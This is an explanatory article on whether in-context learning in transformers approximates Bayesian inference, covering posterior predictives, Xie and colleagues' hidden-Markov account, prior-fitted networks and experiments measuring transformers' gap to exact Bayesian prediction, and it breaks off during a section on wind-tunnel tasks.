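# Whether in-context learning in large language models approximates Bayesian learning, and what capacity limits would mean

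## In-context learning, Bayesian updating and the question that joins them

In-context learning is a change in a language model's predictions caused by material in its prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed. For example, pasting worked examples, instructions or a long manual into the prompt changes the model's subsequent output. Bayesian updating is the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs when data arrive. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked whether in-context learning approximates Bayesian updating, and they still disagree. The answer bears on how much a model could ever learn from its prompt alone.

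### Weights, activations and the context window

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. English tokens are mostly whole words, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a twelve-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. To write text, the model draws a token according to the probabilities it has assigned, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

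The forecast comes from a neural network, which is made of many simple units that multiply and add numbers. The multipliers are called weights, and they stay the same for every prompt. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has about 405 billion of them. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes from an input, so they change with the prompt.

Pretraining sets the weights. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the network, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This procedure is called gradient descent. Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a narrower body of text, such as questions paired with good answers. Once training stops, the weights no longer change, so anything the model learns from a prompt must be stored in its activations.

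Most large language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares token i's query with the key of each token j so far and gives token j a weight proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in a key. The weights add up to one, and the layer's output for token i is the sum of the values vⱼ multiplied by their weights. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft uses the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At the word "it", the tokens "chicken" and "road" get large weights because "it" could still refer to either.

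The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as later tokens arrive, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. This store, called the key-value cache, is the model's memory of its context, and it grows by a fixed amount with each token. For Llama-3-70B, another Meta model, the formula in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives 327,680 bytes per token. This is the product of 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, two bytes per number, and a factor of two because there are both keys and values. A context of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 42 gigabytes. A million tokens would take 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the weights occupy.

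The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a window of 2,048 tokens. Windows have since grown from thousands of tokens to millions, according to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026).

### Learning from a prompt

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give a prompt that fits on one line:

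`hello->bonjour thank you->merci goodbye->`

A capable model continues with "au revoir", although the words "French" and "translation" don't appear in the prompt. Given only "goodbye->", a model would have to spread its probability over definitions, synonyms, lines of code and other continuations. The two examples are enough to concentrate that probability on the French translation.

The term comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They contrasted in-context learning with fine-tuning, which typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. They gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as its context window would hold, and did not change its weights. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one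 example and 71.2% with many, which beat the fine-tuned models of the time under the same conditions.

Definitions of in-context learning have varied since. Jurafsky and Martin reserve the term for learning that improves performance or reduces some loss without gradient-based updates to the weights. Lampinen and colleagues apply it whenever context helps with later predictions, including when a model follows instructions, plays a role, works out what a pronoun refers to, or even repeats an item from earlier in the sequence. Defining it as any change that context makes to predictions, for better or worse, leaves experiments to determine how well the model learns.

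It was unclear from the start whether in-context learning is really learning. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its examples or only recognised tasks it had met in pretraining. An early blog post from the Stanford AI Lab leaned towards recognition, citing tests on 12 models in which replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones hardly reduced performance. Examples with wrong answers can still show a model what kind of task to do, which is enough if it already has the skill. But the same post described GPT-3 picking up an artificial rule that mapped sports to animals and vegetables to sports, where the answers in the examples did matter. More recently, de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, ran a large set of experiments that accounted for memorisation and prompt wording, and argued that in-context learning does meet the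 mathematical definition of learning.

From a Bayesian point of view, the contrast is largely one of degree. Recognising a task means narrowing down a set of possibilities the learner already had, which is more impressive when the set is large and varied.

### Bayes' rule and two ways to judge a coin

A Bayesian learner starts with a hypothesis space, which is the set of explanations it considers, and a prior, which gives each of them a probability. When data arrive, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior. For a hypothesis h and data D, Bayes' rule is P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

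A coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, is either 0.2 or 0.8, and each is equally likely at the outset. Three flips come up heads, heads, tails. If the bias is 0.8, that sequence has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If the bias is 0.2, it has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability that the bias is 0.8 is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. To find the probability that the next flip is heads, the learner averages the two possible biases, weighting each by its posterior probability, and gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Statisticians call this forecast the posterior predictive.

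Now suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior, treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average over all those biases is then (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), a formula due to Laplace. After the same three flips, the average is 3/5, or 0.6.

| Flips so far | Posterior on 0.8 (two possible biases) | Forecast of heads (two possible biases) | Forecast of heads (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
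| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Heads, heads | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Tails, heads, heads would lead to the same final row, because the probability of the data depends only on the counts of heads and tails, not on their order. Such data are called exchangeable.

Both learners follow Bayes' rule exactly, so a forecast of 0.6 can't be called an error until the prior is specified. The same is true of a language model's forecast. Researchers who know the source of the data and the right prior can compute the model's gap to Bayes, which is its prediction loss minus that of the exact Bayesian predictor. The loss on one flip is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of one half has a loss of one bit whether the coin lands heads or tails. Forecasting 0.6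 when the two-bias prior gives 0.68 adds about 0.02 bits of loss on average. The same forecast has a gap of zero if the uniform prior is the right one.

The prior also limits what a learner can learn from data. With the two-bias prior, each head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four. Suppose the true bias is 0.6, and 100 flips give 60 heads. The odds on 0.8 are then four to the twentieth power, over a trillion to one, and the learner forecasts heads with probability of about 0.8. The learner with the uniform prior forecasts 61/102, or about 0.598. Further flips would make the two-bias learner more certain of the wrong answer, because its hypothesis space does not include 0.6.

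### From coins to language models

The claim that a language model learns from context in a Bayesian way concerns its predictions. The model holds no explicit list of hypotheses with probabilities attached, and it need not carry out the multiplications in Bayes' rule, as long as its output matches their result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that if pretraining draws tasks from some distribution, the best possible predictor for that training is the posterior predictive with that distribution as its prior, and that a network that trains well will come close to it.

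Coin flips can be used to test this. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) covers networks trained on flips from many differently biased coins. It predicts that when such a network receives flips from a fair coin, its forecasts will get worse before they get better, because the first head or tail is evidence for a biased coin. Similarly, one head moves the forecast of the two-bias learner in the table from 0.5 to 0.68. This update is perfectly Bayesian, but it makes the forecast less accurate if the coin is fair.

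Models trained on ordinary text are a harder case, because nobody can write down the prior that such text implies. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) reported that large language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. Other work has found close agreement with the rule in narrower settings. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems that coordinate several AI agents, suggests that mixed pretraining data and prompt design both contribute to these violations, so a model might follow Bayes' rule in some settings but not others.

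### Three ways to fall short

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published a post arguing that a model with frozen weights cannot go on learning as people do. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on the post, asked where exactly the shortfall was supposed to lie. Dearnaley began from two conjectures, that gradient descent with suitable settings approximates Bayesian learning and that in-context learning does so too. If in-context learning is nevertheless the weaker of the two, Dearnaley saw three possible reasons:

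- (a) it does not approximate Bayesian learning;
- (b) it does, but the approximation is significantly worse;
- (c) it approximates Bayesian learning well at first, but then reaches a limit on how much it can learn, perhaps before the context window is full.

With the coin, a model of type (a) might forecast 0.68 after heads, heads, tails and 0.5 after tails, heads, heads, which no prior on a fixed bias could produce. A model of type (b) would move in the right direction but stop short, say at 0.62. A coin would not reveal type (c), because a learner has to remember only two running counts. Type (c) would appear when the learner has to remember much more, such as the grammar and vocabulary of an unfamiliar language. The model would track the exact answer over the early pages, but later pages would improve its predictions less than they should, even while the context window still had room.

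A capacity limit in this sense is a bound that would remain even if the context window were longer. In a standard transformer, the cache gains an entry with every token, so the limit cannot simply be a full cache. It would have to lie in what the entries record, or in how well the model uses them when it processes later tokens.

Byrnes took no view on (a) or (b), but replied that Bayesian inference can do only as well as its hypothesis space allows, and that the truth in the cases at issue lies far outside the model's hypothesis space, however large the context. The two-bias learner has the same problem with a coin of bias 0.6. Dearnaley answered that the distance matters. On this account, if a model lacks even hypotheses very close to the ones it already has, the problem is (a) or (b). If it handles nearby hypotheses with almost full Bayesian accuracy, but more distant ones take more evidence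 to reach and are more often missing altogether, the problem is (c). This stretches "capacity" to cover both the room to store evidence and the range of ideas that evidence can select. The two should be kept separate because extra memory doesn't supply a missing hypothesis.

The right response to the shortfall depends on which diagnosis is correct. Dearnaley considered (a) and (b) fatal but thought (c) could be worked around. A model could learn from context up to some point below its limit, and the developer could use the result to generate new training data. Gradient descent could then move the new knowledge into the weights, and the cycle would repeat. However, retraining from scratch is expensive, and retraining in stages risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older abilities.

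"Fatal" seems too strong for (b), since a gap of a few hundredths of a bit may make no practical difference, and a larger one may shrink with better training. Even (a) might be a fault of training that more training can correct. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) takes this approach. But neither more accurate updating nor a larger memory would supply a missing hypothesis, and if it really is out of reach from the prompt, nothing in the context can fix that.

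The diagnosis also affects how much to expect from longer context windows. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths are growing about 30-fold a year and treats very long contexts as one route to continual learning, or continuing to acquire knowledge over time. If (c) is right, a longer window will not let a model keep learning past its capacity limit.

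## Why next-token training favours Bayesian prediction

The posterior predictive is the best possible forecast for a model pretrained on a mixture of sources. The proof takes only a few lines of probability theory, but applying it to a real model requires four more assumptions, any of which can fail.

### Bayes' rule as a frequency in the training data

Suppose a network trains on 10,000 sequences of coin flips, half from coins with a bias of 0.8 and half from coins with a bias of 0.2, and receives only the flips. About 640 of the 5,000 sequences from the 0.8 coins begin with heads, heads, tails, and so do about 160 of the 5,000 from the 0.2 coins. The next flip is heads in about 512 of the 640 and 32 of the 160, which is 544 out of 800, or 68%. This matches the two-bias learner's forecast from Bayes' rule after the same three flips, but here it is a frequency that can be counted in the training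 data without applying the rule.

The same holds for any mixture of sources. If θ stands for the source of a sequence, then

`P(next | context) = Σ P(θ | context) × P(next | θ, context)`

where the sum runs over all the sources. The left side is how often a token follows that context in the training distribution. The right side is the posterior predictive.

The logarithmic loss already used for the coin forecasts, or log loss, rewards a network for matching this frequency. Let p(x) be the true frequency of token x after some context and q(x) the network's forecast. The expected loss is −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x), which splits into two parts:

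- the entropy, −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is uncertainty that no forecast can remove;
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)), which is never negative and equals zero only if q matches p for every token.

For the coin, the divergence is the 0.02 bits lost by forecasting 0.6 instead of 0.68. Averaging over all contexts gives the general result, which Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, use as the basis for their experiments. For any predictor Q and the exact Bayesian predictor B,

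`expected loss of Q = expected loss of B + expected KL(B ‖ Q)`

The last term is the gap to Bayes. A similar result holds for squared error, where the best prediction is the posterior mean. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the squared error into a gap to Bayes and a posterior variance. The variance is the same for every model and shrinks as the context includes more examples.

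The exact Bayesian predictor also loses little by not knowing the source. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind report, gives a bound that follows from the mixture formula. Over a whole sequence, the predictor loses at most log₂(1/P(θ)) bits more than one that knows the source, where P(θ) is the source's prior probability. With two equally likely coins, the bound is one bit in total, however many flips there are. For a source with a prior probability of one in a million, the extra loss is at most about 20 bits. If the source has a prior of zero, there is no such bound, and the extra loss can keep growing for as long as the sequence continues.

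### Four premises

To conclude from this that a trained model predicts in a Bayesian way, one has to assume that:

1. the training data are a mixture, with a new source for each sequence;
2. training reaches the lowest possible loss;
3. the architecture can compute the posterior predictive;
4. the prompt comes from the same mixture as the training data.

In-context learning requires training data from a mixture of sources, so that something varies between sequences but stays fixed within each one. If every coin in training landed heads with probability 0.8, the best forecast would be 0.8 after any sequence of flips, and the network would have nothing to learn from context. Ordinary text plausibly has the required structure, since a document tends to keep its subject, author and format. A single long stream might too. Ortega and colleagues point out that a learner with finite memory must keep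 returning to some earlier memory state, which divides the stream into stretches that act like separate tasks.

Real text is not a series of independent draws from a fixed set of sources. Feder and Urbanke argue that without such draws there is no well-defined Bayesian predictor for the model to imitate, and they expect the match to fail in that case. Training to reduce loss would still move the model towards the right conditional frequencies, but nobody could calculate them by averaging over a known list of hypotheses.

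*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies what a network learns on the way to the optimal predictor. The training documents came from D topics, each a list of probabilities for K words. The optimal predictor works out which of the D topics a document belongs to. A simpler rule gives each word a probability of (its count so far + 1) / (words so far + K). This rule extends Laplace's formula from two outcomes to K, and it is the exact Bayesian answer for a document on a topic that never appeared in training.

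With many topics, transformers learned the simpler rule first. They moved towards the optimum only once the training tokens outnumbered the roughly D × K probabilities that define the topics. Their remaining excess loss then shrank in proportion to D × K divided by the number of training tokens, while their loss on new topics rose. A network that has not reached the optimum can therefore still be Bayesian, but with a broader prior than the optimal predictor's.

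If a network could use only the most recent flip, its best forecast for heads after heads, heads, tails would be 0.32, because it would see only the tail. The right answer is 0.68, and no amount of training would close the gap. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) proves that a network needs memory to reach the Bayesian optimum. The paper calls the general requirement realizability, which means that some setting of the weights must produce the optimal predictor.

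Attention makes Bayesian prediction easier for a transformer. According to Feder and Urbanke, attention layers find and add up the relevant evidence, such as the number of heads in a series of coin flips, and the layers between them turn the totals into a forecast. This gets harder when the evidence is spread over the whole context. In one of their tests, each token encoded a pair of values, and the code changed with every sequence. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairing, while eight-layer transformers with more training came close to the exact Bayesian answer.

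Real networks fall short of exact Bayesian prediction because their architecture is limited and their training data is finite. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) calls the error from the first cause approximation error and the error from the second generalisation error. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, Wakayama and Suzuki proved an upper bound on the gap to the Bayesian predictor. Part of that bound shrinks only as the number of pretraining prompts grows, so longer prompts do not remove it.

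**A prompt from the training mixture.** The two-bias learner facing a coin of bias 0.6 has already shown what can go wrong when a prompt comes from outside the mixture. Feder and Urbanke tested the same problem on transformers. In training, each token was again a label for a pair of values, this time with a fixed code, and each value followed its own random chain. At test time the researchers secretly shuffled the 64 labels, so that the two values no longer formed independent chains. They calculated that the exact Bayesian predictor would lose 2.237 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the source, however long the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer was losing 2.309 bits per token more than that predictor.

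That transformer reached the wrong answer by following Bayes' rule, but the derivation does not guarantee that a network will follow the rule on sequences that almost never occur in training. The expected KL divergence is an average over the training distribution, so departing from the rule on such sequences would barely raise the loss. In Wakayama and Suzuki's bounds, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between the inputs in the prompt and those in pretraining.

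### Prompts that look unlike documents

Few-shot prompts, which list a few worked examples, are unusual text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie and colleagues (2021) give the example of a prompt that states Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". A biography typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". GPT-3's most likely continuation is still "Polish". Xie and colleagues asked when a Bayesian predictor would recognise the pattern within the examples despite the unusual transitions between them.

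"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" models documents with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random through a series of hidden states and produces a token at each step. The latent concept, θ, is the table of probabilities of moving from any state to any other. Each document has one concept, drawn from a prior. A concept might correspond to the format of a biography. A prompt contains n examples of k tokens each, all generated from one concept θ*. Each example starts afresh, and a delimiter such as a line break separates it from the next. The language model has to predict the last token of a further example.

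Xie and colleagues took the premises about training and architecture for granted by assuming that the language model matches its training distribution exactly. They also assumed that θ* is one of the training concepts, that delimiters are not much likelier under one concept than another, and that θ* gives every transition a nonzero probability. They still had to prove that the posterior would settle on θ*.

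With coins, each flip multiplies the odds between two biases, and here each example does the same for two concepts. After n examples, the data have multiplied the odds on a rival concept θ against θ* by exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles below zero, the rival's odds shrink exponentially. The tokens within each example push r down and the joins can push it up, so Xie and colleagues required that, for every rival,

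`KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim`

Here KLⱼ measures how badly, on average, the rival predicts the jth token of an example. The two ε terms bound the errors from starting each example afresh and from the delimiter. When this distinguishability condition holds, the model's most likely answer becomes the correct one as the number of examples goes to infinity.

Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they add terms to its left side. These terms cover the question as well as the answer, which helps explain why examples with random answers can still be useful. The posterior may never rule out a rival that is too similar to θ* to meet the condition, but such a rival also makes similar predictions, and the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

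To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset called GINC, with five concepts, 1,000 training documents and about 10 million tokens. They trained transformers of three sizes and an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept or had random transitions instead of concepts, and when the prompts used concepts absent from training.

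The failure on new concepts seems to conflict with GPT-3's success on the artificial rule mapping sports to animals. The Stanford AI Lab post suggests that a concept may have several parts, such as a grammatical pattern and a subject, which a Bayesian learner can combine in new ways. Copying and swapping are common operations in text, so a strange task might still be a new combination of familiar parts. If so, a large model's hypothesis space is much bigger than the list of tasks in its training data, though the GINC experiments did not test this idea.

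The results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, with 64 examples of ten tokens each, also show how little the average loss can reveal about in-context learning:

| Network | Loss on held-out documents | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

Xie and colleagues took the rise in accuracy from 12 to 16 layers as a sign that size helps even at equal loss, but the error margins of the two accuracies overlap. The LSTM is clearer evidence that accuracy on prompts depends on more than loss, because it had slightly higher loss than the larger transformers but was far more accurate. We would expect this if prompts are so unlike the training documents that errors on them barely affect the training loss.

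Reordering the same four examples in GINC prompts changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, treats such order effects as departures from the Bayesian ideal, because the order of independent examples carries no information. The effects in GINC may not be departures, because under its training distribution a prompt is one continuous document, so even the exact posterior predictive could depend on the order. Xie and colleagues scored the networks against the most likely answer under the true concept, not against the posterior predictive, so their results don't show how much of the variation was error.

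A small test on GPT-3 used LAMBADA, a benchmark for completing passages. Five short examples gave 69.8% accuracy and ten different ones gave 71.4%, while repeating the same five gave 69.6%. The differences are small, but they fit the Bayesian account, because repeating an example makes the prompt longer without adding evidence.

### Training on a chosen prior

The premises are easier to satisfy when researchers generate the training data themselves. In the procedure of Ortega and colleagues, a program draws a source from a prior, generates a sequence from it and trains a network to predict each observation from the ones before it. The network's memory resets before the next sequence, but its weights carry over. This is meta-learning, in which slow training produces a network that can then adapt quickly with its weights fixed. The network never receives the identity of the source, so it can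 lower its loss only by using the earlier observations. Ortega and colleagues call the result amortised inference, because training does the computation for Bayesian updating in advance.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on coins in this way and plotted its memory states. Since only the counts matter, heads then tails should lead to the same state as tails then heads. The plotted states formed a grid very similar to the one that theory predicts. Ortega and colleagues also called it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimum, and noted that behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalises.

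*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a practical tool, the prior-fitted network. The user specifies the prior by writing a program that generates artificial datasets. A transformer trains on many of these datasets by predicting hidden answers from the remaining examples. It can then take a real dataset as its context and make predictions in a single pass. The network estimates the posterior predictive directly, without first approximating the posterior and then averaging over it as conventional methods do.

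Experiments tested this on Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth functions for which an exact answer exists. The network's forecasts and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and they got closer as the number of training datasets increased. When the smoothness and other settings were unknown, no exact formula was available, but the network came closer to the right answer than two standard methods and ran at least 200 times faster.

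Prior-fitted networks are strong evidence that transformers can learn Bayesian prediction from ordinary training. But they have two advantages that language models lack. Their designers chose the prior, and also gave the transformer no information about the order of the examples, so shuffling them cannot change the prediction.

### Three meanings of "Bayesian"

To call in-context learning Bayesian could mean any of three things:

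- the model's predictions match the posterior predictive;
- the model represents a posterior over hypotheses in its activations;
- training is itself a Bayesian update over possible weights.

The derivation supports only the claim about predictions, because log loss depends on a network's output and not on how the network produced it. With a uniform prior on a coin's bias, one program could store a probability for every possible bias and update them all after each flip. Another could count heads and apply Laplace's formula. Their forecasts and losses would be identical, though only the first program stores a posterior. As Feder and Urbanke put it, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) makes the related philosophical point that correct posterior predictions do not show how a learner acquired its concepts or whether it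 believes what they express.

Finding out whether a model represents a posterior requires looking inside it. The LSTM's grid of memory states is such internal evidence, but it shows a record of counts from which one could calculate a posterior, not necessarily the posterior itself. Cagnetta and Christensen cite work that found a more direct representation in transformers, where a linear function of the activations gives the probabilities of the hidden states.

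Dearnaley conjectures that in-context learning and gradient descent each approximate Bayesian learning. During in-context learning, the hypotheses are possible sources of the prompt. If gradient descent were Bayesian, the hypotheses would be possible settings of the weights, and the evidence would be the whole training corpus. The derivation gives a reason to expect the first conjecture to hold, at least for prompts that resemble the training data. It does not depend on the second, because any training method that reached the minimum loss would give the same predictions on the training distribution. The two conjectures therefore need separate evidence.

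## How closely small transformers match the exact Bayesian answer

The most direct way to test Dearnaley's conjecture about in-context learning is to train a network on data from a known source and measure how far its predictions are from the exact Bayesian answer. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, ran an early version of this test on regression, where a network predicts a function's value from a few examples. Sufficiently capable transformers followed the Bayesian predictor whether the training data came from one family of functions or a mixture of several, but departed from it on functions from outside those families. Later experiments use sequences of tokens, which are closer to text, and measure the difference in bits.

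### Informed Bayes

Feder and Urbanke published the most detailed of these experiments in October 2026. They trained transformers with two, four or eight layers on several families of random sources, drawing a new source for every sequence. The networks received only the tokens, not the probabilities that generated them. Feder and Urbanke compared the networks with a predictor called informed Bayes, which is given the family and the prior but has to infer the particular source from the same tokens as the network.

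The transformer and informed Bayes are each compared with a predictor that knows the source exactly. If informed Bayes has a loss 0.038 bits per token higher than that predictor's, and the transformer has a loss 0.040 bits per token higher than that predictor's, the transformer's gap to Bayes is 0.002 bits per token.

In the simplest family, coin flips, one two-layer network trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another trained on coins with any bias between 0 and 1. Each had about 117,000 weights. The first network should do better on new sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, because its prior is the right one. An exact Bayesian predictor with the two-bias prior saves 2.290 bits over 256 predictions compared with one that allows any bias. The first network saved 2.293 bits compared with the second, and both figures have a standard error of 0.015. The networks had therefore learned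 both to count heads and to make different forecasts from the same counts, depending on the prior they were trained on.

The other families are Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next token depend on the current one. They include the product sources described earlier, in which each token labels a pair of values. When the code linking labels to pairs was the same in every sequence, transformers with two layers nearly matched the exact Bayesian answer. With 64 labels, the gap after 1,024 tokens was below 0.01 bits.

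### Finding a hidden code

In a harder version, the code changes with every sequence. Each of sixteen labels stands for one pair of values from a two-valued and an eight-valued variable, which gives 259,459,200 essentially different codes. Informed Bayes averages over all of them. Not knowing the code adds about 27.5 bits to its total loss over 1,024 predictions, just under the upper bound of 27.95 bits from Ortega and colleagues for that many equally likely codes.

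| Predictor | Training sequences | Gap to Bayes after 1,024 tokens, in bits (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | none | 0.086 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.105 and 0.096 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.091 and 0.082 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.069 and 0.019 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.002 and 0.002 |

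Four times as much training barely helped the two-layer networks, which suggests that two layers are too few for the computation. The eight-layer networks were still improving. In one run, doubling the training from 12.8 to 25.6 million sequences cut the gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. The eight-layer networks were also wider and followed a different training schedule, so depth alone may not explain their success. The two four-layer runs differed only in their random starting points and training data, yet one ended with a gap almost four times the other's.

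Even the eight-layer networks fell short of informed Bayes in the middle of a sequence, with a gap of 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 tokens, about ten times the gap after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the averaging is hardest there. Early on, the posterior is close to the prior, so there is little to compute. Late in the sequence, one code has nearly all the probability. In between, many codes remain plausible. A network cannot go through 259 million codes one by one, as informed Bayes does, so it has to find a shortcut, such as comparing which labels tend to follow which. Over the whole sequence, the eight-layer networks lost about 9 bits more than informed Bayes, while the two-layer networks with the least training lost more than 100.

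### Four further predictions

A network might match the Bayesian learning curve but respond to unusual data differently from a Bayesian predictor. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out how informed Bayes would behave in four further situations before testing the transformers.

In the mismatched-source test, the researchers secretly shuffled the 64 labels of a product source. They predicted that informed Bayes would lose 2.237 bits per token, but that is the limit for infinitely long sequences. On the actual test sequences, informed Bayes was still losing 2.299 bits after 1,024 tokens. That is the fairer comparison for the two-layer transformer, which lost 2.309 bits, only 0.010 more. The difference was much larger early in the sequence. It was 0.209 bits after 32 tokens, and four-layer networks reduced it to about 0.062.

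In the test with a changing source, one or both of the hidden chains switched to new probabilities after 256 tokens. Informed Bayes assumes that sources never change, so evidence from before a switch keeps distorting its forecasts. The two chains are independent, so two switches should increase its loss by exactly twice as much as one. After 1,024 tokens, one switch added 0.173 bits per token to the transformer's loss, and two added 0.350. Any predictor that models the chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the result mainly tests whether the transformer modeled them separately. However, the transformer's total loss was also within 0.003 bits of informed Bayes.

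When a token first appears in a sequence, the sequence contains no examples of what follows it. In one family, though, the same tokens are common after every token, so the earlier part of the sequence still helps predict the next one. After 64 tokens, informed Bayes had a loss 0.799 bits lower than a uniform guess on these predictions, and the transformer's loss was 0.793 bits lower. In a family without shared preferences, the earlier tokens don't help, and the transformer improved on a uniform guess by less than 0.0005 bits.

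**Copying.** When a token recurs, a predictor can guess that the next token will be the one that followed it last time. To measure how much this helps, the researchers trained a second network on shuffled sequences, so that it could learn token frequencies but not order. For one type of source, the ordinary network's advantage over the second network after 64 tokens was 0.263 bits, compared with 0.262 bits between the equivalent Bayesian predictors. When order carried no information, looking for it increased the loss of both the ordinary network and informed Bayes.

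The clearest departure from Bayes' rule was in the coin-flip experiments. Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.2 for 128 flips and 0.8 from then on. By the switch, a Bayesian learner that considers only those two biases is almost certain of 0.2, and it needs roughly another 128 flips to recover. The network trained on the same two biases had a loss up to 0.174 bits per flip lower, which means it was not following Bayes' rule. Training barely enforces the rule on sequences this rare. The network trained on all biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its Bayesian counterpart.

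### Wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) compared different kinds of network on tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels. Each task has a known posterior and far too many possible sources of data for a network to memorise. In one task, the network sees pairs from a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one pair at a time, and predicts the next output. Another uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states. A third tests whether the network can recall which item came with a given cue.

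For the first two tasks, the error is the average difference between the entropy of the network's forecast and that of the exact Bayesian forecast. Two different forecasts can have the same entropy, so this error can be small even when the forecasts differ. Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the two forecasts for their transformers and found about 0.001 bits or less on both tasks.

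| Network | Matching (error in bits) | Hidden Markov model (error in bits) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Mamba, like an LSTM, carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, but how that memory changes depends more on the current token. The feed-forward network received the whole context at once and had neither attention nor a running memory. Networks for the first two tasks had between 2.7 and 4.8 million weights. Another transformer, tuned for the hidden Markov task, had an error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length and 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long.

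These tasks are easier than the number of possible sources suggests. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match 20 inputs to 20 outputs, but the exact forecast gives equal probability to every output not yet used. In the hidden Markov task, each sequence begins with a description of the source, so the network only has to track the hidden state. Feder and Urbanke's task was harder because their networks also had to infer the source.

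The LSTM's failures also need careful interpretation, because an LSTM beat the transformers on the GINC prompts of Xie and colleagues. GINC has only five concepts, which a model can store in its weights during training, whereas each wind-tunnel sequence has a new source. Agarwal and colleagues accept that better training methods might narrow the differences.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a follow-up, reports a task on which transformers fail badly. The task uses 16 symbols and two types of rule. Half the sequences follow a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around after 15, and the rest follow a random one-to-one matching. Three examples that fit a rotation raise the probability that the rule is a rotation from 0.5 to 0.995, because a random matching would rarely produce such examples.

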